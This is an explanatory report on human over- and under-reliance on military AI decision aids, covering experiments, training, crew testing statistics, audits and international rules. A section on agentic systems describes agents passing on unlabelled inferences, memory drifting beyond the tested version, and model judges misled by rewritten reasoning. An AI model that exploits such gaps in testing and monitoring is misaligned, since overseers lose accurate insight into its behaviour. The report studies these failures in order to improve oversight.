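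Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the officers using Lavender had no reasonable time to verify its output, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias. On this view, responsibility lies with whoever set the pace of the work, and a remedy would have to start with them.

#### What people do under time pressure

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied how a shorter deadline affects planners. Their 16 participants, mostly MIT students, had five minutes to match Tomahawk missiles to missions, and could do so by hand or ask the software for a plan. The software's plans always met the basic requirements, such as the right type of warhead, but usually weren't the best possible.

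In one scenario, new orders reversed the mission priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving participants 90 seconds to plan again. The odds of using the automation more were twice as high in this scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), and overall performance did not differ significantly. Boussemart and colleagues attribute the increase to time pressure. Participants may also have used the automation more because they had to make two plans instead of one, which gave them more occasions to ask for help.

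The participants' comments suggest that a deadline can also cause under-reliance. Several said they should have used the automation after the orders changed but were under too much pressure to think of it. Some refused to use it because they didn't know the algorithm and believed they could do better by hand, and these people seemed to struggle most with the new orders. The person who scored best in the hurried scenario took the software's plan and improved one part of it.

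The software never broke a basic requirement, so the experiment can't show whether hurried planners would catch a dangerous mistake. With only 16 people, the experiment could also have missed a real change in performance. Its most practical lesson is that operators need to practise using the automation before they are short of time.

### Spending review time where errors cost most

In some situations, forces have strong reasons to act quickly. A mobile missile launcher may move before a half-hour review ends, and then fire at a city. An air-defence crew may have less than a minute to respond. Forces can also lose people while they deliberate, so a check that prevents one wrong strike but regularly lets launchers escape may do more harm than good.

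Supporters of AI also argue that it can free up time for important decisions. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that, "in a perfect world", software handles technical details and lets people concentrate on questions such as compliance with the laws of war. That happens only if commanders keep some of the saved time for review instead of using all of it to strike more targets. According to Oliverio, witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

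Reviewers can spend more time on some cases than on others. Under the earlier threshold rule, a check is more worthwhile when the machine's answer is doubtful, a mistake would be serious and a delay would do little harm. Ten reviewers who receive 1,000 nominations an hour could spend ten seconds on each of 900 low-risk cases and four and a half minutes on each of the other 100. They might reserve the longer reviews for buildings, places near civilians and nominations that rest on a single source. Commanders can also have fixed targets reviewed in advance, or limit the number of nominations to what their staff can check.

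Sorting cases by risk can also fail, because it depends on data too. A school that the database lists as a military facility could be placed among the 900 low-risk cases and get only ten seconds of review. The sorting should therefore use a separate source on civilian activity, and reviewers should fully check a random sample of the low-risk group. If 2% of those 900 cases were in the wrong group, checking 45 of the 900 for five minutes each would take about four more reviewers and find roughly one error an hour. That would miss most of the errors, but within a day it would show commanders that they couldn't rely on the sorting.

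## Training operators for machine errors

A reviewer with only ten seconds for a case can still make a useful check if they know where the machine tends to go wrong. Operators may not learn this from ordinary practice with a reliable aid. Suppose 1% of an aid's labels are wrong and checking each one takes 30 seconds. An operator who checks 100 labels spends 50 minutes finding one error on average, and has a 37% chance of finding none. Each correct label makes the next check seem less worthwhile. Once the operator stops checking, wrong labels may also make checking seem unnecessary, because nobody notices them.

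*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a feedback loop. When the aid is right, the operator trusts it more and checks it less. Checking less saves effort and usually has no bad consequences, which reinforces the behavior.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and found complacency in experts as well as novices, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. Simple practice did not eliminate it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Several experiments suggest that training can reduce the bias if trainees see the machine fail, though it probably cannot eliminate it.

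### Practising with a machine that fails

Much of the evidence comes from a simulator at the Berlin Institute of Technology, in which participants look after a spacecraft's life-support system. When something breaks, an automated aid sounds an alarm, gives a diagnosis and suggests a repair. Participants can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but they also have two smaller tasks to do.

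In an early experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, some trainees saw a diagnostic aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could fail. The first group checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly. However, they didn't look at the instruments any more often when the aid gave no alert, so they were no better prepared for a fault it missed.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then tried the reverse with 23 engineering students in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. One group trained with an aid that missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told these trainees which faults they had overlooked. The other group trained with a perfect aid and received only a warning. In the test, the aid missed two faults and then misdiagnosed a third.

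| | Met missed faults in training | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument checks per minute while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practising with faults that the aid missed greatly reduced errors of omission but did not reduce errors of commission. By the time the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, every participant had encountered two faults it missed, one of them immediately before, and about three-quarters still followed its advice. An air-defence crew that has practised finding bombers the system failed to announce may therefore be no better at rejecting a false "hostile" label.

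The group that had only received a warning caught up after experiencing one miss in the simulator, but a warship's crew may not survive its first miss.

A later experiment on a similar simulation tested 45 people a week after their training. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to error when it gave a wrong diagnosis instead. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), people got used to a perfect aid, which then gave either wrong advice or none. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than no advice. If trainers have time for only one kind of failure, this is a reason to choose wrong advice, unless a missed threat would do far more damage.

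#### How long the lesson lasts

The clearest evidence that experiencing an aid's failures can make people less likely to accept its wrong advice comes from the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, with 88 engineering students. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. The aid then gave everyone either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Of the 44 people who had seen the earlier error, 2 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

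The early failure also sharply reduced trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but the extra checking continued after trust returned. In the longer sessions, people who had seen the aid fail looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify its later correct diagnoses, compared with 92% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. Trainers should aim for this result, because it shows that a crew can keep checking a machine without continuing to distrust it.

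Those sessions lasted at most two hours, though, and both failures were wrong diagnoses. People were no more likely to follow the final wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5, so the experiment doesn't show complacency growing with each success. Months of nearly perfect output could still have effects that didn't appear within two hours.

Manzey and colleagues also looked at why 11 people followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six had skipped part of the check. Four had opened every necessary reading but could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although the flow was much lower. Only one person followed the aid knowing that the evidence contradicted it. Teaching operators to open the right readings is therefore not enough. An instructor could have trainees say what each reading is and whether it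 fits the aid's diagnosis before they accept that diagnosis.

### How failure training can cause under-reliance

Training that packs many errors into a short course can make a reliable machine seem unreliable. Suppose a trainee sees 50 labels, half of them wrong, and then joins a unit where only 2% are wrong. If the trainee judges the machine by the average of all the labels seen so far, it will take about 250 more labels for the estimated error rate to fall to 10%. Until then, a trainee who needs to be 90% sure before acting will hesitate over labels that are 98% likely to be right. Something similar may have happened in the Australian gunner simulation, where half the labels were wrong.

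Using the true error rate in training would avoid this but take too long, since a trainee would need to see 500 labels to encounter ten errors. A better compromise is to include extra errors, tell trainees that the course contains far more than they will see in service, and give them the real figures.

Teaching operators the conditions in which the machine fails also helps. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 labels come from normal conditions and 1% of them are wrong, while the other 50 come from jammed radar and 40% of them are wrong. Overall, about 3% of the labels are wrong. A crew that recognises jamming can find 20 of the 30 or so errors by checking just those 50 labels, which it couldn't pick out from the overall error rate alone. The drone-imagery task analysed by Blaha and colleagues suggests that people can learn such conditions.

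Training should also include correct labels that look suspicious. If every suspicious-looking label in a course is a machine error, trainees can score perfectly by rejecting all of them. Manzey and colleagues do not report how often their participants rejected correct diagnoses, so their results cannot rule out an increase in under-reliance.

### What the US Army learned about Patriot crews

The training Patriot crews received before the 2003 war in Iraq did not teach them to recognise false alarms. Two of Patriot's about eleven engagements in that war, or 18%, were of friendly aircraft. The Army's board of inquiry called for another look at how much expertise the operators of such a lethal system need.

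A team from the Army Research Laboratory spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train and work. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the general who requested the study was also worried about crews' "lack of cognizance" of what their displays showed. The Berlin students similarly opened the right readings without taking them in.

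The laboratory's later work on training distinguishes routine expertise, the ability to carry out a known procedure quickly and correctly, from adaptive expertise, the ability to recognise that a situation doesn't fit the procedure and work out what to do instead. Repeating a standard missile drill builds routine expertise, which crews need when they have less than a minute to act. But if the symbol for an incoming missile always marks a real missile in the drill, crews also learn not to question the symbol.

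In an adaptive scenario, the instructor changes the problem in response to the crew's decisions. A track labelled as a missile might turn out to be a returning jet with a dead transponder. If the crew then starts holding fire on every descending track, the next one could be a real missile. To learn the difference, crews need many varied cases, each followed by a discussion, so this training takes much more time than certifying that they can complete a drill.

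The laboratory recommended changes to training and to command and control, but it is less clear how much of this the Army adopted. The laboratory's reports show what the researchers thought crews needed, but not whether crews received the extra time or made fewer errors afterwards.

#### Keeping manual skills

The loss of skill that Hawley and colleagues warned about can contribute to over-reliance. An operator who has rarely identified aircraft manually has less basis for disputing the machine's label and may struggle to take over when the machine stops working.

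Manzey and colleagues found a small loss of skill within a single day. In their first experiment, 56 students worked without help, then most used one of three aids for two hours, and then everyone worked without help again. Students whose aid had only diagnosed faults or recommended actions got better at keeping the oxygen level stable by hand, while those whose aid had also carried out the repairs got slightly worse. None of the aids measurably harmed the students' ability to diagnose faults without help, perhaps because the students had kept checking the aids' diagnoses.

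The same experiment shows why manual skill is useful even while the machine is working. When the aid misdiagnosed a fault, 13 of the 14 people working without it identified the fault correctly, but 18 of the 42 people with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis. Because many people with an aid did not use the skill they had, crews need to practise disagreeing with the machine while it is running as well as working without it. Regular manual sessions, such as the ten-minute handovers described earlier, only give them practice at working without it.

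### General AI education or practice on the system

A general course on AI can explain why test results may not hold in the field and why a confident answer can be wrong. It is cheaper than simulator time and can reach everyone. It can also change decisions. In Skitka's flight-simulation experiment, teaching students about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, but not the number of events they missed when the automation failed to announce them.

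Evidence from armed forces is weaker. The US Military Academy made "The Human and the Machine" a special academic theme for 2024–25, and its cadets later followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians. The study compared cadets with civilians but did not test any training, so the headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the result. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, said that such training "could be effective", but that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the wider military.

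Defense One also reports that 79.5% of cadets found AI "exciting", compared with 61.6% of the public. These attitudes may affect whether officers adopt a system, but they don't show whether officers can spot a wrong label. The nine-country aircraft experiment, the DASH trials and the Australian simulation measured performance but did not compare kinds of training.

Practice on the specific system has better experimental support, mainly because it lets people rehearse the check they will need. It also takes far more time. Eight hours of practice for each of Maven's 100,000 users would take 800,000 hours, or about 400 years of full-time work. Armed forces could instead give everyone a short general course and reserve failure practice for people who approve strikes or identify aircraft. Instructors would need to update the practice cases whenever the software changed, or crews would learn to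 look for errors that the machine no longer makes.

Training individuals also has limits when the organisation discourages doubt. An officer who has learned to spot an outdated target record still needs a commander who will wait while someone checks it. Heng, writing about decisions to go to war, argues that education should be combined with ways to challenge groupthink and with institutional safeguards such as internal audit trails.

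### Fatigue and staff turnover

In a 2011 experiment with the Berlin simulator, students checked an automated aid's diagnoses more thoroughly when they were tired than during the day. Seven of the 16 students who met the aid's first wrong diagnosis during the day followed it, compared with only one of the other 16, who met it after more than 20 hours awake. Sleepy participants spent about 23 seconds verifying each correct diagnosis, compared with 20 seconds during the day, and looked at more of the necessary readings. They may have been compensating for tiredness they could feel.

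This extra care slowed the students' responses to one of their other tasks at night, and those with the most automated aid had more trouble when they had to work by hand again. An air-defence crew with several urgent tracks may not have a less important task it can neglect. A long deployment is also very different from one night awake. TWZ's *Overworked U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter* quotes a general as saying that one Patriot battalion had been in the Middle East for close to 500 days. That figure shows how hard the Army works these units, but not how fatigue affects their reliance on the machine. Training exercises could include night shifts to test this effect, and supervisors could avoid sudden returns to manual work during the longest shifts.

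Turnover limits how much expertise a unit can build. If operators need a year to become good at handling unfamiliar cases and leave after two, only half of a steadily rotating crew has reached that level at any time. Keeping them for three years would raise the share to two-thirds. Departing operators also take their experience of the machine's mistakes with them. Units can preserve some of that experience by recording real errors and correct outputs that crews wrongly rejected, then turning both into practice cases. New operators could then practice in their first week on mistakes that their predecessors took two years to encounter.

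## Testing and rules before and after fielding

Training can teach a crew where a machine fails, but commanders also need evidence that the crew and the machine work well together. Tests of the software alone can't provide that evidence, because one crew may fire on the same label that another would check first.

### A test of crew and software together

Suppose an air force wants to know whether its crews rely appropriately on new identification software. A good trial would work like this:

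- Serving crews take part, with the experience and procedures they would have in the field.
- Testers know the right answer for every track, because they wrote the scenario or are replaying a recording with a confirmed outcome.
- The software's mistakes are of the kinds it really makes, and appear about as often as in service.
- Each crew works some sessions at a normal pace and others with more tracks than it can comfortably handle.
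- Before the trial, testers set one limit for accepting wrong labels and another for rejecting right ones. The design has to meet both limits at both workloads.

Other crews should work through the same scenarios without the software. Otherwise testers can't tell whether a crew that accepted a wrong label from the software would have made the same mistake on its own.

When testers check the limit on rejecting correct labels, they should report "harmless" and "hostile" labels separately. In the earlier example of a quiet night, the aid correctly labelled 931 harmless tracks and 19 hostile ones. A crew that rejected half of the correct "hostile" labels would still accept 99% of all the correct labels.

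### How many machine errors the test needs

Suppose the crews see $n$ wrong labels and accept none of them. The true acceptance rate, $p$, could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no acceptances is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

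(The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, rounded up from 2.996.) Showing that crews accept fewer than 1% of wrong labels therefore takes about 300 wrong labels without a single acceptance. Any acceptances raise the number:

| Limit to demonstrate | Wrong labels needed if crews accept none | If they accept one | If they accept two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

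If the software is wrong 2% of the time, crews have to judge 15,000 labels to see 300 wrong ones. At 30 seconds each, that is 125 hours of work, or two and a half hours for each of 50 crews. Testers could save time by planting more errors, but people tend to check a machine more when they see it fail often, and the test would then overstate how well crews catch errors in normal use.

The 300 trials also have to be independent, but trials with the same crew are not, because a careless crew will probably be careless several times. A standard correction divides the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of wrong labels each crew sees and $\rho$ measures how alike one crew's responses are. If $\rho$ is 0.1, ten crews seeing 30 wrong labels each count as only 77 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 4% instead of 1%. Fifty crews seeing six each count as 200, for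 a bound of 1.5%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 75 crews seeing six each.

A strict test can also fail a good design. If crews' true rate of accepting wrong labels is 0.5%, they have only a 22% chance of accepting none in a test of 300. With 2,000 wrong labels, testers could allow up to 12 acceptances and still demonstrate a rate below 1%, and the same crews would pass about 79% of the time.

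Few designs would get operators to accept as few as 1% of wrong suggestions. In the convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, people with the best display accepted 19%. It makes more sense to base the limit on the harm a wrong action would do. If the software produces 20 wrong labels a month, operators who accept 10% of them will take two wrong actions a month, and operators who accept 1% will take one every five months. Two a month might be acceptable if the action is sending a drone for a closer look, but not if it is firing a missile.

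### What agentic systems add

The 3/n rule assumes that every trial tests the same system, which is often untrue of agentic systems. These systems, now usually built on language models, pursue a goal over many steps, choosing their own sources, using software tools and passing tasks to other agents. The US Department of War launched one, Agent Network, in June 2026. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options.

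*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO. It identifies eight assumptions behind these practices and argues that agentic systems weaken all of them. The paper bases this conclusion on reasoning about the methods and systems, not on running tests, and notes that classified programmes may already have dealt with some of the gaps.

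An agent has more chances to make a mistake when a task takes many steps. If each of 20 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 82%. In practice the steps aren't independent, since an early mistake changes what the agent does next. A tester who grades only the final answer may also miss an unsafe earlier step.

Long chains also make it hard to choose representative test cases. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that proposes two transfers of units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before it begins. A tester who classifies both as "reassign a unit" and tests only one could easily miss the dangerous case.

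The system can also change without a software update. Suppose an agent maintains a ship's picture of the surrounding traffic from one watch to the next. It may pass on its own inferences with the sensor reports without labeling them as inferences. The officer who takes over then can't tell the agent's inferences from observations, and the agent's stored memory now differs from the one that testers examined. Because the software version is the same, nothing triggers a new test.

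False outputs can be especially convincing when several agents contribute. Separate agents planning supplies, strikes and reconnaissance may each produce a sensible plan but assume different timetables. The fault appears only when the system combines the plans. An error can also seem more credible as each agent repeats it. Automated checks between agents catch badly formatted messages more easily than false messages in the correct format.

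Using another language model to grade the results helps with large numbers of them but adds its own errors. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, rewriting an agent's reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised a model judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They recommend validating model judges before using them, and using them to explore and sort cases, not to certify a system.

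They think testers can still support narrower claims, for example that the system stays within a defined mission, that software blocks forbidden actions before they happen, or that results from identical runs differ by no more than a certain amount. They also suggest keeping a frozen copy of the tested system and regularly running it on a sample of live inputs. If its outputs diverge from those of the system in service, the old test results may no longer apply.

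The paper does not assess methods for testing operators' reliance. Richard and colleagues reason that reliance can be calibrated only against a known level of machine performance, so that level must be established first. This is logical, but crews may receive these systems before that happens. As a stopgap, testers could record several hundred outputs from an agentic system, establish which are right, and show the same recordings to every crew. The 3/n rule could then be used again, but the test would not cover outputs the system might produce later, and crews could not ask the system follow-up questions.

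### Why an update can make crews' habits wrong

An update can improve the software and still make the crew's decisions worse. In the earlier jamming example, a crew that checks only the labels given under jamming catches about 20 of the software's 30 errors.

Now suppose an update nearly fixes the jamming problem but makes the software worse at recognising slow aircraft. The number of wrong labels falls from 30 to 20, made up of one jammed label, 15 labels for slow aircraft and four others. The crew still checks only the jammed labels, so it catches one error and misses 19, almost twice as many as it missed before the update.

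Carmakers have already faced the problem of changing a system without retraining its users. Kahn and colleagues describe Tesla's December 2023 recall of two million cars, which added alerts and controls to keep drivers attentive while using Autosteer. Tesla made the change through a software update, without training or certification, and drivers could skip the written summary and ignore some of the new safety features. Kahn and colleagues also cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable system carried their trust over to systems that might be less capable.

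Something similar could happen when a military system changes its language model, as Maven has. Officers who learned where Claude tended to go wrong can't assume its replacements make the same mistakes, even if the screen looks the same. Before such a change, testers could run the old and new versions on the same recorded cases and list every answer that went from right to wrong. Crews could then practise on those cases, which would take much less time than repeating the whole course.

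### What logs can reveal in service

Once a system is in use, its logs can show how crews' reliance changes, although each measure has more than one explanation:

| What the log records | Possible warning sign | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Officers reject fewer outputs each month | The software has improved |
| Checking time | Reviews get shorter as the queue grows | Officers have become quicker, or the cases are easier |
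| Errors confirmed later | More accepted outputs turn out to be wrong | Investigators are looking harder |

Richard and colleagues point out that approvals can rise because the system is more reliable or because approving has become routine. They recommend recording officers' reasons for each rejection. These reasons help, but someone also has to find out whether the officer or the system was right.

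Suppose officers receive 2,000 nominations from the software in a month, accept 1,900 and reject 100. Investigators examine a random 100 of the accepted nominations and find three wrong, which suggests that officers accepted about 57 wrong ones. They also follow up all 100 rejections and find that 40 were right and 60 were wrong. The software therefore made about 117 wrong nominations, and officers accepted 57 of them, or 49%. They rejected only about 2% of the right ones. A commander who knew only that 97% of accepted nominations were correct could not tell that officers were missing about half of the software's mistakes.

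The estimate is rough because three errors in a sample of 100 are consistent with about 12 to 160 wrong acceptances. A few months of audits would narrow that range.

Airports use a more direct method, in which software adds fake images of weapons to some X-ray scans and records whether the screener notices. An armed force could do the same by planting wrong target nominations, but one that went unnoticed on a live target list could kill people, so the test is much safer in exercises.

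### What current rules require

Governments have written several sets of rules for military AI, and most call for human judgement, training or testing. None of the rules discussed below limits how often operators may accept wrong advice or reject correct advice.

#### US Directive 3000.09

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The directive also calls for training, realistic testing and controls that trained operators can readily understand. After a software change, testers must make sure critical safety features still work.

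The directive does more than ask for human approval, because it also calls for realistic testing, which could reveal over-reliance. But it doesn't require testers to measure reliance, or to retest operators when an update changes the errors the machine makes. Its stated concern is failures that lead to unintended engagements, and it doesn't mention under-reliance.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive has a larger gap. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute this gap to the assumption that such software preserves human judgement because a person still authorises the attack. In their view, the software has already narrowed the decision by then.

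The evidence from Minab and from the experiments on recommendations supports them on this point. They propose extending the directive to make a named person accountable for each engagement and to require operators to carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. They also want legal reviews, logs and readable records of the AI's reasoning. These proposals address over-reliance but not under-reliance, and reviewing every target at every stage would take many more reviewers.

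Deciding what belongs in a weapons policy is difficult. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

#### The Political Declaration, the UK and NATO

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision aids. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though it isn't legally binding. Under one clause, states should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, make judgements that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The clause doesn't cover under-reliance, and a state could satisfy it by running a course without checking whether the course changed anyone's decisions.

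The UK's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, sets five principles for AI in defence, including clear human responsibility, appropriate understanding of a system's outputs and demonstrable reliability. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued a directive, JSP 936, on how projects should apply them. The principles require more than a signature on each decision, but they don't require data on operators' behaviour. Their closest reference to under-reliance is that there may be a strong ethical case for using a system that does good, but this concerns whether to adopt a system, not whether an operator should follow it in a particular case.

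NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use for AI require testing throughout a system's life, "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They don't mention automation bias or under-reliance, and evidence that the software is reliable could satisfy the testing requirement without any test of how operators rely on it.

#### The UN talks

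The most explicit international wording on automation bias is in a draft from a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which meets under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) called for measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It also asked states to ensure, through training and tests that included realistic simulations, that commanders and operators understood what the weapons could do.

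States disagreed about how firm these requirements should be. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine argued that the bias paragraphs should use "must" instead of "should", because taking precautions in an attack is a duty. Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted the tests to include realistic simulations, while Britain asked whether simulations were needed in every case.

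On 3 September, the chair presented a revised draft and explained a small change that is important for reliance. Because understanding is "difficult to ensure", according to a second United Nations transcript, the text would instead ensure that the system can be understood. A state could then comply by examining the system and its manual, whereas the old wording required it to find out what its operators had understood. The draft still included a provision on automation bias at that point, which one delegation praised, according to United Nations records of the debate.

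The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the report's description of an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The article warns that this description could cover parts of a sensor network that only might contribute to an attack. It would probably still exclude a system like Maven as long as an officer has to approve each strike, even though the officer can rely too heavily on the system's recommendation when giving that approval.

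A review conference in November then considered what to do with the report. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". After a night of concessions, states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which means any state can block the result. The experts will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

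| Rule | Covers decision aids | Asks for evidence of operators' behaviour | Mentions under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Only as part of a weapon | Indirectly, through realistic testing | No |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Yes | No, it asks for training | No |
| UK principles (2022) | Yes | No, they ask for understanding and responsibility | No |
| NATO principles (2021) | Yes | No, they ask for tested systems | No |
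| UN draft (3 September 2026) | Mostly not | No, it asks for measures against automation bias | No |

### The cost of delay

Many officials think the military already takes too long to approve new systems. In June, President Trump told the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A November memo was meant to reform the Pentagon's historically lengthy approvals for weapons that stop drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). If testers must find 300 wrong labels before such a weapon is approved, a base without one may lose people during the wait.

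This is a good objection to demanding a 1% error rate from everything. It is a weaker objection to testing itself, because a smaller test can still catch serious problems. A trial with 29 wrong labels can show that crews accept fewer than 10% of them. Testers should also compare the results with how crews perform today. If crews misidentify 15% of aircraft without the software and 5% with it, waiting for proof of 1% would lead to more deaths.

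Forces can also field a system in stages. They might first use it to suggest where to point a camera, then extend its use to weapons once the logs and audits support that. Richard and colleagues recommend staged fielding for agentic systems, with an expiry date on test evidence and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. A temporary approval can become permanent because everyone has come to depend on the system, so an expiry date helps only if someone is willing to switch the system off when that date passes.

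Skipping the test can also cause delay later. The standby order after the first Patriot shootdown reduced the protection the system was there to provide. A short trial with returning friendly jets might have exposed the classification problem before the war. The amount of evidence required before fielding should depend on where the system will operate. An anti-drone gun at a remote outpost under daily attack could reasonably enter service after a few days of trials, but fielding the same gun beside a civilian airport requires much stronger evidence that its crew will reject a false alarm.
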